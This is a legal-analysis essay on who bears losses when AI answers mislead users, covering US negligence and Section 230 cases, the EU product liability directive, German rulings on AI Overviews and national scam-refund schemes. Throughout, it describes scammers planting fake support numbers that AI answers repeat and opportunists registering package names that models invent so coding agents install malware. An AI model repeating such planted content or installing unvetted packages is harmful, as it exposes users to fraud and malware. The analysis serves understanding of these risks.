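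The gun maker and bank cases are easier to distinguish from an AI answer, because those companies supplied something to the wrongdoer, while the AI provider gave false information to the victim. Courts also give weight to continuing control, which someone who lends a car has and someone who sells it doesn't. A provider that runs a chatbot controls every new answer, whereas a developer that has released an open model is more like the seller. The phone case is harder for the victim to distinguish, because the programmer could have checked the package just as the driver could have watched the road.

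New York's highest court returned to the subject in November 2026, when it dismissed claims against Meta, Google and Reddit over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. The victims had argued that social media companies addicted and radicalised the shooter. The court dismissed the claims because the shooter's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain" (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*).

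That decision helps AI providers less than it appears to. A fake support line is an ordinary fraud, not an extraordinary act. The majority also limited its ruling to a case where the product allegedly harmed the criminal and not the plaintiffs directly, whereas when a criminal exploits an AI model's error, the model misleads the plaintiff. Goldman adds that the court was badly divided and that its short, unsigned opinion was not written to guide later cases. One concurring judge did worry about how far liability would spread if a company had to answer for the harmful acts of any of its users, and that concern also applies to AI.

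OpenAI is making similar arguments in suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Those suits concern misuse, because the criminal was the user. A ruling for OpenAI on either ground wouldn't settle what a provider owes a user who asked in good faith and got a false answer.

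### What published warnings change

Whether a crime was foreseeable depends partly on what had happened before. In *McKown v. Simon Property Group, Inc.* (2015), which concerned a shooting at a shopping mall, the Washington Supreme Court held that a business must protect its visitors from crimes that similar past acts make foreseeable. Businesses have a special duty to people on their premises, so the case is only an analogy for a chatbot provider.

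By this measure, fake support numbers have been foreseeable since at least the summer of 2025, when newspapers and security firms reported them. It is less clear whether the attack using invented packages was foreseeable. Lanyado, OWASP and many others had warned of it, but very few reported crimes clearly fit it. A provider could argue that the warnings described only a possibility. The programmer could answer that under section 448 it is enough that the provider should have realised somebody might take the opportunity, even if nobody had before.

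A specific warning is much stronger evidence of foreseeability than a general one. Suppose a researcher tells a provider that its model keeps giving one unregistered package name, the provider does nothing, and six months later a user installs malware under that name. The provider would struggle to argue that the crime was unforeseeable. Its reply to the researcher could also be used as evidence, because even a message that the report is "out of scope" for a reward shows that the company received it.

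Publicity can also weaken the victim's case, because the more widely people know that chatbots invent packages, the easier it is to argue that a professional programmer should have checked the package.

### Carelessness and whether care would have helped

An error alone doesn't prove carelessness, since nobody knows how to build a model that makes no errors. The victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the provider didn't take. The programmer can argue that the provider should have checked the package name against a registry, and the traveller can argue that it should have checked the support number against the airline's own website.

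The precaution must also be one that could have prevented the loss, which is a serious problem for the programmer. A registry check would not catch an invented package name that an opportunist had already registered, so a provider that carelessly skipped the check could still win.

The programmer would need to point to a different precaution. They could argue that the product should have warned about a new package from an unknown publisher, or that the provider should have tested its model earlier, while the name was still free, and trained it not to give that name. Both arguments are plausible, but an expert would have to show that the measure would have caught this name.

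The traveller has an easier case, because checking the answer against the airline's website would have exposed the error at any time. The harder part is proving what the AI answer contained. Answers vary, so without a screenshot or a saved conversation the case may depend on the traveller's memory.

### When the loss is only money

The sections of the Restatement (Third) that favour victims cover physical harm. For purely financial losses, most states apply some version of the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims unless the victim also suffered an injury or property damage. One reason for the rule is that a single careless statement can cost an unlimited number of people money.

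The traveller who pays a scammer has lost only money, so an ordinary negligence claim would probably fail in many states even if the traveller could prove the rest of it. The programmer's claim depends on what the malware did. Destroyed equipment is property damage, but courts may disagree about whether erased files are, and stolen passwords or cryptocurrency look more like financial loss.

Negligent misrepresentation is the main way around the rule. Under section 552 of the Restatement (Second), someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business can be liable for money that others lose by justifiably relying on it. The standard example is an accountant whose careless audit misleads a known lender.

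Section 552 fits AI answers poorly in two respects. It covers information supplied to guide people in business transactions, so it might protect a programmer at work but probably not someone booking a holiday. It also protects only a limited group that the supplier means to guide, whereas a public chatbot answers anyone. A paid coding assistant sold to one company is a better fit, because the provider knows who its customer is and what the answers are for.

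Many of the known losses are also too small to justify a lawsuit. A lawyer can't profitably sue over a $768 shuttle booking, and combining many victims' claims in one lawsuit is difficult when each victim saw a different answer and had a different conversation with the scammer.

### Whether an answer is a product

Under product liability law, the victim would not always have to prove carelessness, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. However, American courts have usually refused to treat information as a product.

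The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate what they had picked, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

The Ninth Circuit had earlier treated aeronautical charts as products, and in *Winter* it explained that a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. One of the chart cases, *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), is especially relevant to planted content because the chart maker was liable for a defective chart even though it had accurately reproduced a faulty landing procedure that the government had designed.

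An airline's phone number in a paragraph of text looks more like the mushroom book. An installation command is closer to the chart, since the programmer uses it mechanically and may never read it as an opinion. A coding agent that chooses a package and installs it is closer still, because the user receives an action rather than a statement. The victim could then argue that the software's design is defective, for example because it can run a stranger's code without a check.

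In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction. A mother had sued over a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. The judge let her product claims continue where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The question is still open, and Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI denies in the Florida State cases that ChatGPT is a product.

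A victim who had lost only money would gain little from winning this argument, because ordinary product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses.

### Section 230 and the scam locksmiths

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people publish through them. Under it, a service can't be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The most relevant decision for fake support numbers is the D.C. Circuit's *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (2019), which involved much the same fraud before AI answers existed.

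People who are locked out want the nearest locksmith. According to the complaint, scam locksmiths exploited this by publishing hundreds or thousands of websites for supposedly local businesses, with false addresses or none. Call centres supplied phone numbers with local area codes. Search engines then showed these businesses on maps as though they had shops in the neighbourhood.

The plaintiffs were 14 legitimate locksmith companies that had lost business, not customers whom the scammers had cheated. They sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo for false advertising, fraud, abuse of monopoly power and other wrongs. They claimed the three companies knew many listings were false and kept them to force honest locksmiths to buy advertisements. Because the case ended before the court heard any evidence, the judges had to assume the alleged facts were true.

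Under the court's three-part test, Section 230 protects a defendant if it runs an interactive computer service, someone else provided the information, and the plaintiff wants to hold the defendant liable as the publisher or speaker of that information. The locksmiths disputed only the second part, so the outcome depended on who had provided the false locations.

The question was easy for the scammers' own websites, because the search engines had only republished them. The locksmiths stressed that the companies knew about the fraud, but the court held that knowledge makes no difference, because a warning that other people's content is unlawful doesn't turn it into the service's own speech.

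The maps raised a harder question, because the search engines had made the pins themselves. The court held that turning a scammer's street address into a pin only changes the format. Some scammers had given no address, only a service area and a local area code, and the locksmiths said the search engines placed those pins arbitrarily within the area. The court held that the search engines were protected here too, because the scammer's information still limited where the pin could go and a neutral algorithm treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike. The locksmiths' claim that scammers had "tricked Google" weakened their case, because it implied that the algorithm had processed the false information in the normal way.

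In a footnote, the judges declined to hold that Section 230 protects everything a service derives from other people's information. In its closing paragraph, the court also rejected the companies' suggestion at the hearing that they would be immune even if they had invented addresses themselves. An invented address would not be information that someone else had provided.

One of the locksmith companies, Baldino's, had already lost a similar suit. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal without citing Section 230, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Search Engines Aren’t Liable for Indexing ‘Scam’ Locksmith Listings* (2018). Search engines may therefore have other defences against such claims even where Section 230 doesn't apply.

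### Whether an AI-written answer is different

The court's last point applies almost exactly to invented packages. If no website contained the name before the model produced it, nobody else provided it, and Section 230 should not protect the provider. The argument is weaker if the model picked up the name from a mistaken tutorial, because the provider might claim to have repeated somebody else's error. It would need evidence of where the name came from.

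A victim of a fake phone number has a much harder case. The scammer wrote the number and usually the claim that it was the airline's official line. If the AI answer repeats both, it resembles a map pin made from a scammer's address. A victim who emphasises that scammers poisoned the answer may strengthen the provider's defence, as the locksmiths did when they said that Google had been tricked.

The victim's best reply is that a written answer does more than reformat its sources. The statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. An AI answer that places a scammer's number among genuine advice from other pages arguably helps develop that information. If a page lists a number as a travel agency's and the AI answer calls it the airline's, the AI answer has added the false claim. The reply is much weaker when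 the answer copies the scammer's sentence almost word for word.

A court in Munich, Germany, has treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement. According to PPC Land, the court found that the Overview had combined material from several sources into a structure that none of them had. Connor reports for the broadcaster DW that the judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the links. Google said it would appeal. The judges weren't applying Section 230, so the ruling has no direct authority in the United States, but an American plaintiff could use the same reasoning to argue that the provider helped create the content.

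A Ninth Circuit ruling of August 2026 made Section 230 less useful to defendants in the western states. According to Techdirt, the court treated the statute as a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that, as a result, a company that loses on Section 230 early in a case can't appeal immediately. A provider could still win on this ground, but perhaps only after a long and costly case, which gives it more reason to settle.

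### Disclaimers and the user's own fault

Most AI products warn that they can make mistakes. Courts haven't settled how much these warnings protect the provider, and the best evidence comes from defamation, the law of false statements that damage someone's reputation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after the evidence showed that the user had seen such warnings. Google relied on *Walters* in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), but the Delaware Superior Court judge refused to consider Google's disclaimers at that stage because nothing in the record showed their wording or who had seen them.

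A disclaimer would probably matter most in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, where the victim's reliance must be justifiable. But a general warning at the bottom of a page gives the provider little protection when the answer presents a support number as official, and even less when an agent acts before anyone reads the warning.

The victim's own carelessness usually reduces the damages. If a programmer loses $10,000 and a jury finds them 30% at fault, they recover at most $7,000. Most states bar recovery once the victim's share of fault reaches a cutoff, typically around half, so a programmer 60% at fault would recover nothing there. A jury may expect a professional to look up an unfamiliar package, but expect less of an elderly traveller who has already tried the airline's own phone number and chat.

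Juries can also assign a share of the blame to the criminal. If nobody can find the criminal, some states make a careless defendant pay the criminal's share as well as its own. In other states, a provider that was 20% at fault would pay only 20% of the damages.

### Suits over false AI answers

The closest cases are defamation suits over false answers from AI products. No criminal exploits the error in these suits, and the victim is the subject of the answer rather than the user who received it, but they show how courts handle a provider's responsibility for what its model writes. By 2025, plaintiffs had filed at least six such suits in the United States within two years, according to PPC Land.

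Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has the case with the clearest financial losses. It says Google's AI Overview falsely claimed that the state's attorney general had sued it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claim. The company put its 2024 damages at $24.7 million and later estimated its total losses at about $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

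Wolf River also alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the false claim. If that is true, nobody else provided the information, and Wolf River is in the same position under Section 230 as someone misled by an invented package. A ruling in its favour would help the traveller much less, because the wrong number was on the cited page.

Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google over its AI's false claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. At this early stage Starbuck needed only to show that success was possible, so the decision is weak evidence about who will win. The judge even accepted that the AI might have given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from the AI itself.

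Google made three arguments, and none relied on Section 230. It disputed damages, whether anyone else had received the statements, and whether it had acted with the required state of mind. Google may have left out Section 230 because it saw little chance of showing that somebody else had written the statements, but it could also have had tactical reasons, and the omission doesn't settle the law.

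*Starbuck* also suggests that notice may matter more for invented content than for copied content. Starbuck had written to Google's legal department before the model produced any of the 22 statements he sued over, and the judge treated this as possible evidence that Google knew of the problem. In the locksmith case, similar knowledge was irrelevant because the information came from someone else. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Starbuck dropped a similar case against Meta, so that dispute produced no ruling either.

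The economic loss rule would not bar a claim for physical injury. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. His suit could show what duty a provider owes to a user who relies on a wrong answer, without a criminal's role complicating the question.

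### How strong a claim could be

The strongest claim would come from a business customer whose hosted coding agent installed malware under a package name the model had invented, destroying the customer's equipment, after a researcher had warned the provider about that name. The provider would have made the error, decided whether the agent ran any checks, and known what might happen. Section 230 should not apply because nobody else would have written the name, and the damage would not be purely financial. Liability would also put the cost on the only party that could have corrected the model.

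The business's contract with the provider may still limit or exclude damages. The provider could also argue that the business gave the agent too much access. No known case involves a similar combination of facts.

A provider's strongest general argument against liability is how large that liability could be. A product that answers billions of questions will make many mistakes, and the provider can't predict which ones criminals will exploit or how much each user could lose. For this reason, courts limited liability for careless statements long before AI. Providers that feared unlimited claims might also refuse to give phone numbers or recommend unfamiliar packages, even when the answer would have been right and useful.

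That argument is persuasive for an isolated error but much less so for one that a provider knows its product repeats, because the provider can then identify the danger and fix it. Making providers liable only after a specific warning would limit their exposure, but it would leave the first victims without compensation and might discourage providers from looking for errors.

Under current law, the traveller would probably lose in most states, because the loss is only money and Section 230 may well protect a provider whose model copied the number. The programmer has a stronger argument against Section 230 protection but would struggle to prove that an ordinary check would have prevented the installation.

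### Hosts and companies that run agents

Package registries and code-sharing sites are in a stronger legal position than AI providers because the opportunist wrote the package. A claim that the registry should not have published it resembles the claim that failed in the locksmith case. By the same reasoning, a registry that ignored a warning would probably keep its legal protection, so it has little legal incentive to act quickly.

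Section 230 doesn't protect a host from liability for what it writes itself. Spira and colleagues traced some of the agents' wrong identifiers partly to the ClawHub marketplace's own installation guide. If a court agreed that the guide had caused the error, ClawHub could not claim that somebody else had provided it, though the victim would still have to prove negligence.

A company whose agent installs malware can be both a victim and a defendant. If the malware steals customers' data, the customers may sue the company for letting an agent install unreviewed software on a machine that held their data. Blaming the thief would be a weak defense, because theft is the main reason for protecting data. The company could try to pass the cost on to the AI provider, but a jury might well find the company more at fault because it chose what the agent could access.

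The company can't simply blame the agent. Techdirt reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. It is harder to determine which person that is. If a malicious package took control of a company's agent and used it to break into another firm, the criminal behind the package would be the obvious culprit, but the other firm might find only the company and the provider to sue.

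### Proposed legislation

Several proposals would change these rules. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective ones. This would weaken *Winter* as a defence for providers, but a victim would still have to show that the system was defective and that the defect, not just the criminal, caused the harm.

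A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill could matter where a malicious package turns an agent against other companies, but it has little bearing on a fake phone number. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

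Other proposals are broader. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines and payments to victims when chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The wording of the law would determine whether a chatbot that repeats a scammer's number "participates" in the fraud.

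Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If the final law let individuals sue, victims could avoid having to prove that the provider owed them a duty of care. If only the government could enforce it, victims would still depend on whatever state negligence law Congress left in place.

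## How European product law and national scam laws divide the loss

One obstacle for victims in American courts is that a provider can argue that the criminal's act cuts off its liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) rules out that argument for defective products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under Article 13, a producer's liability to the victim stays the same even if someone else's act also contributed to the damage.

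A directive is an EU law that each member state must carry out through national law. This one replaces a directive from 1985 and keeps its main principle, that the victim of a defective product doesn't have to prove that the producer was careless. It also makes clear that software is a product.

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the final text before official publication, includes the full numbered recitals, which explain the articles and guide judges but don't bind them. Recital 13 treats AI systems as software, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats their providers as manufacturers. Recital 55 illustrates Article 13 with the example of a third party exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity.

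Slopsquatting closely resembles that example, because the opportunist exploits a predictable weakness in the model. The provider could still try to recover the money from the opportunist, but would first have to find them.

Article 13 helps only a victim who has proved that the product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, and that the directive covers that kind of damage. The last condition alone excludes most people who call a fake support number.

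### Which losses count

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Malware erases a home user's photos, and there is no backup | Yes |
| Malware erases the photos, but the user can restore them for free | Probably nothing to claim |
| Malware erases files that the user also needed for work | No |
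| Malware ruins a computer that the user also needed for work | Yes |
| Malware copies passwords or private files | No, though data protection law may help |
| A caller pays a fake support line | No |
| A company loses data, equipment or money | No |

The directive excludes property only if the owner uses it exclusively for work, but it excludes data with any professional use because lawmakers feared too many lawsuits otherwise. Most programmers who install an invented package at work would therefore have no claim for their files, and neither would their employers.

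Stolen cryptocurrency is harder to classify. Moving coins out of a wallet doesn't destroy or corrupt any data, so a court might treat the theft as a purely financial loss, which recital 24 excludes. The classification may also depend on whether the coins are property under national law.

The traveller who pays a scammer has lost only money. If the fraud caused a medically recognised psychological illness, the traveller could in principle claim for the illness and the cost of treating it. The payment would probably still be excluded, because it caused the illness rather than resulting from it.

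For the losses it covers, the directive bars providers from limiting their liability in the terms of use and bars national law from setting a ceiling. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the directive also drops the old rule that victims bore the first €500 of property damage. A home user could therefore claim a few hundred euros for recovering erased photos, though a lawsuit might not be worth the effort.

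### Whether a wrong answer is a defective product

Recital 13's exception for information could matter more to AI providers than Article 13 does. Although software counts as a product, information does not, so product liability doesn't apply to the content of media files or e-books, or to "the mere source code of software".

The exception follows the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), which held that a newspaper containing harmful advice was not a defective product. On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung published a columnist's advice to leave horseradish on the skin for hours, and a reader who followed it was hurt. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) explains that the court looked for a defect in the characteristics of the product itself. The paper and ink were not defective, and the bad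 advice was a service, which the directive of the time did not cover.

An AI provider would argue that its software also works as intended and that a wrong phone number is only bad advice. *Krone* concerned advice about using another physical item, so the comparison with a package or a phone line is fairly natural.

The victim's best reply is that an AI product's design determines its answers, whereas the paper a newspaper is printed on has no influence on what the columnist writes. The software's characteristics include whether it searches the web, which pages it relies on and whether it checks a package name. Recital 32 supports this view because it makes manufacturers liable for the harmful behaviour of products they designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

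As under American product law, the victim's case is weakest when the product gives a phone number in text and strongest when an agent installs a package itself. In the agent's case, the harm comes from what the software did, and recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". If the user instead runs an install command that the product wrote, the provider could argue that the command is mere source code. The Court of Justice has not yet applied *Krone* to an AI system.

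If the answer or action counts as part of the product, the victim must still show that it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The public knows that chatbots make mistakes, which helps the provider. But under recital 31, a warning can't make a defective product safe, so small print about possible errors would not protect the provider on its own.

A provider could also argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is whether the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, including research the provider never read, would have revealed it. This defence would probably fail, because Lanyado and others had described invented packages by 2023.

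### Proof, the victim's own fault and free software

Victims in American courts may struggle to prove what an AI answer contained. Article 9 lets a European victim who shows that their claim is plausible ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which could include records of the conversation. If the provider fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

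Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The provider can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that a registry check would not have caught the name.

Article 13 treats the victim's carelessness differently from the criminal's act. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was also at fault. The recitals mention people who neglect to install a security update. By analogy, someone who ignored a clear warning about a new package from an unknown publisher could lose part of the claim. Someone who only failed to research a familiar-looking name has a better case, since producers must allow for predictable lapses of attention.

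The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a small coding model would not be liable if the model invented a package name. If a company built the same model into a commercial coding assistant, the company would be liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the product. A free chatbot can still be a commercial product and fall outside the exemption, particularly if the company uses its customers' personal data for other purposes.

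The 1985 directive will still govern products placed on the market before 9 December 2026, including most of today's chatbots, so a product's age will matter for several years. A substantial change, including one made through a software update, can turn software into a new product, but a routine correction probably would not. Giving a chatbot the ability to run commands might count as substantial if the provider's original risk assessment did not consider it, because it creates a new hazard.

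### From directive to national law

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their own laws. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled its final vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. The governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the law passed that week. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December and allow claims for lost data.

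Austria will probably miss the deadline. Januschewsky reports that a public consultation on the draft closed on 12 November and that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. The delay matters because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Austrian judges would have to interpret the old law in line with the new directive as far as the old law's wording allows. A victim who lost out because of the delay might have a claim against the Austrian state, but would have to bring a second lawsuit.

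The directive doesn't change national negligence law, so whether the traveller can recover the lost money that way depends on the country. Germany's main negligence provision protects listed interests such as health and property, so it generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. France's general rule on fault doesn't exclude them, but the traveller would still have to prove that the provider was careless.

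The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such claims easier for victims who had to prove carelessness. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a link between the carelessness and the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law would still have decided which losses counted, so the directive would have helped a traveller in France more than one in Germany.

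### German rulings on AI-written answers

The closest European court decisions concern people and companies that AI answers described falsely. In the first, LG München I (2026), a Munich court treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement. When a publishing house's name was searched together with the German word for "scam", the Overview described the publisher as known for dubious practices and falsely connected it with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

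The judges banned most of the statements in an interim injunction on 28 May 2026. One of their main reasons was that none of the linked pages had made the false connection. Google had therefore created it, and could not rely on the protection that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, gives to companies that store other people's content. The judges also pointed out that Google could have compared the Overview with its sources.

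Both reasons apply well to an invented claim but poorly to a planted phone number. The scammer's page does contain the number, so checking the answer against its source would reveal no error. The judges were also concerned that victims of an invented statement would have nobody else to sue, since no website had published it. A traveller who is given a planted number can, at least in theory, sue the scammer who wrote the page.

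The traveller would get more help from the judges' reasons for rejecting Google's argument about checking the links. They held that an Overview is a complete statement that gives readers no particular reason to check it, and that being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to read all the linked pages.

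A court in Aachen extended this reasoning to Google's AI Mode on 24 September. AI Mode had confused a doctor with another professor and attributed the other man's criminal conviction to him (Pfitzer 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The doctor and his lawyer complained to Google, which refused to act. The court found that Google could easily have discovered the mistake by running the doctor's objections through its own AI.

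A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June in a case about trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The judges held that users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial communication. Grünecker thinks this approach better reflects how AI search works.

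The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they involved different kinds of claim. The Munich and Aachen courts dealt with false statements about a person or company, while the Berlin court asked whether Google was advertising something. An answer that gives a fake airline number falls between these cases. It makes a false statement about the airline, but the main harm may not be to the airline's reputation.

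None of the three courts awarded money to anyone who had followed a wrong answer. The Munich and Aachen courts ordered Google to stop making certain statements, under a German rule that doesn't require proof of fault. An airline might try to use the same rule to have a fake support number removed. That would protect later callers but would not repay people who had already been scammed.

### What the AI Act and the Digital Services Act require

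The EU's AI Act offers the traveller little. As LG München I observed, a person can complain to a market surveillance authority under the Act, but the complaint is separate from a claim for compensation. The Act's accuracy rules apply to high-risk systems, such as certain AI tools used in hiring or medical devices. A general search assistant that gives out phone numbers isn't normally classed as high-risk. Its provider must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, but that disclosure wouldn't warn them that the number is wrong.

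The DSA places heavier duties on the largest search engines, including Google Search. Their providers must assess whether their services create systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Large numbers of planted support numbers in AI answers could be relevant to that assessment. But the duty concerns the service as a whole, so one wrong number doesn't prove that a company neglected it.

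Users can seek compensation under Article 54 of the DSA for losses caused by a company's breach of its duties under the Act. In principle this could include money paid to a scammer. But the traveller would have to show which duty Google broke and that obeying it would have kept the number out of the answer, and Google controls most of the evidence.

### A company that answered for its own chatbot

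Recovering money lost through a wrong AI answer can be much simpler when no criminal is involved. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered the case of a customer whose grandmother had died. The airline's website chatbot had told him he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused the refund because its actual policy didn't allow applications after travel.

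Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It also saw no reason why the customer should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

The loss in *Moffatt* was purely financial, so the case shows that such a loss doesn't always defeat a claim about an AI answer. But Air Canada was describing its own fares to its own customer, knew the right answer, and had kept the disputed money. A search company that gives out a scammer's number has no such connection to the traveller's booking, and the scammer has the money. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. *Moffatt* is a better guide to what an airline owes when its own chatbot gives the wrong number than to what Google owes.

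### Sharing scam losses by statute

Some countries no longer rely on lawsuits to divide scam losses. Their laws or official rules assign the loss in advance to banks and other companies, and a victim can often claim without identifying where the scammer's number came from.

Britain has the most direct system. Since October 2024, banks have normally had to refund customers tricked by a scammer into making a bank transfer within the United Kingdom. The customer's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the customer's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. It can refuse a grossly negligent customer, unless the customer was vulnerable. The scheme doesn't cover card payments or international transfers, though other rules protect many card users.

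The EU is reforming its payment rules. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that a bank must refund a customer in full when a scammer poses as that bank. They also agreed that an online platform should repay the bank for the refund if the platform had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This gives platforms a financial reason to act on reports, which existing law often does not provide.

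The platform rule may not cover an AI answer. The DSA defines a platform as a service that stores and spreads information at a user's request, and a scammer doesn't ask Google to store an AI Overview. A forum where the scammer posted the number fits that definition much better. The Munich judgment could even count against banks here, because an answer that is Google's own statement is harder to describe as content that Google hosts for someone else.

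Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, makes companies responsible for their own failures instead of guaranteeing victims a refund. Companies in designated sectors must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. A victim can seek compensation from any company whose breach contributed to the loss, through a complaints body or in court. The largest fines exceed A$50 million. The government chose to cover banks, phone companies and some digital services first, and for search engines it specified paid advertising, so an AI answer that repeats an unpaid page would probably fall outside the first stage.

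Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns the loss in a fixed order. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending real-time transaction alerts, it pays the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed in one of its own, such as filtering scam texts, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers phishing through fake websites and messages, but not payments that customers approve themselves or details they give away over the phone.

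| Scheme | Who pays | Limit | AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The two banks, half each | £85,000 per claim | Refund available whatever the source of the number, but the AI provider pays nothing |
| EU reform | The customer's bank, which may recover from a platform that ignored a report | Full refund, if the scammer posed as the bank | Probably outside the platform rule |
| Australia | Any covered company whose breach contributed | No automatic refund | Probably outside the first stage |
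| Singapore | The bank, then the phone company, if either failed in its duties | The whole loss | A fake login page may count, but a fake support call does not |

The main advantage of the British approach for a victim of a poisoned answer is that nobody has to reconstruct it. The approach also pressures banks, which can delay a suspicious transfer or close a scammer's account. Its weakness is that a bank can't correct an AI product. If refunds never cost the AI provider anything, the scheme gives the provider no reason to check support numbers. Guaranteed refunds might also make some customers less careful, which is one argument for the excess and the exception for gross negligence.

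### The same call in London and Berlin

Suppose a traveller in London gets a fake airline number from an AI answer and transfers £600 to the scammer's British account. If the bank deducts the full £100 excess, the traveller gets £500 back. A traveller in Berlin makes the same mistake and transfers €600 to an account in Germany. The product liability directive doesn't cover the payment, German negligence law probably doesn't either, and the planned EU refund wouldn't apply because the scammer posed as an airline.

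| Who bears the loss | London | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | £100 | €600 |
| Traveller's bank | £250 | €0 |
| Scammer's bank | £250 | €0 |
| AI provider | £0 | €0 |

The Berlin column applies if neither bank broke any other rule and nobody catches the scammer. The London traveller could lose as much as the Berlin traveller if the money went abroad. On a £100,000 transfer, the London traveller would lose at least £15,000.

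The positions are reversed for a home user whose AI agent installs malware under an invented name and loses years of family photos. The British refund scheme doesn't apply because the victim never transferred any money, and Britain's product liability law dates from 1987 and doesn't clearly cover software. In Germany, the victim could sue the agent's provider under the new law if the provider placed the agent on the market after that law took effect. The provider could not reduce what it owed by blaming the criminal. It would more likely argue that the agent was as safe as people could expect, or that the victim had approved the installation.
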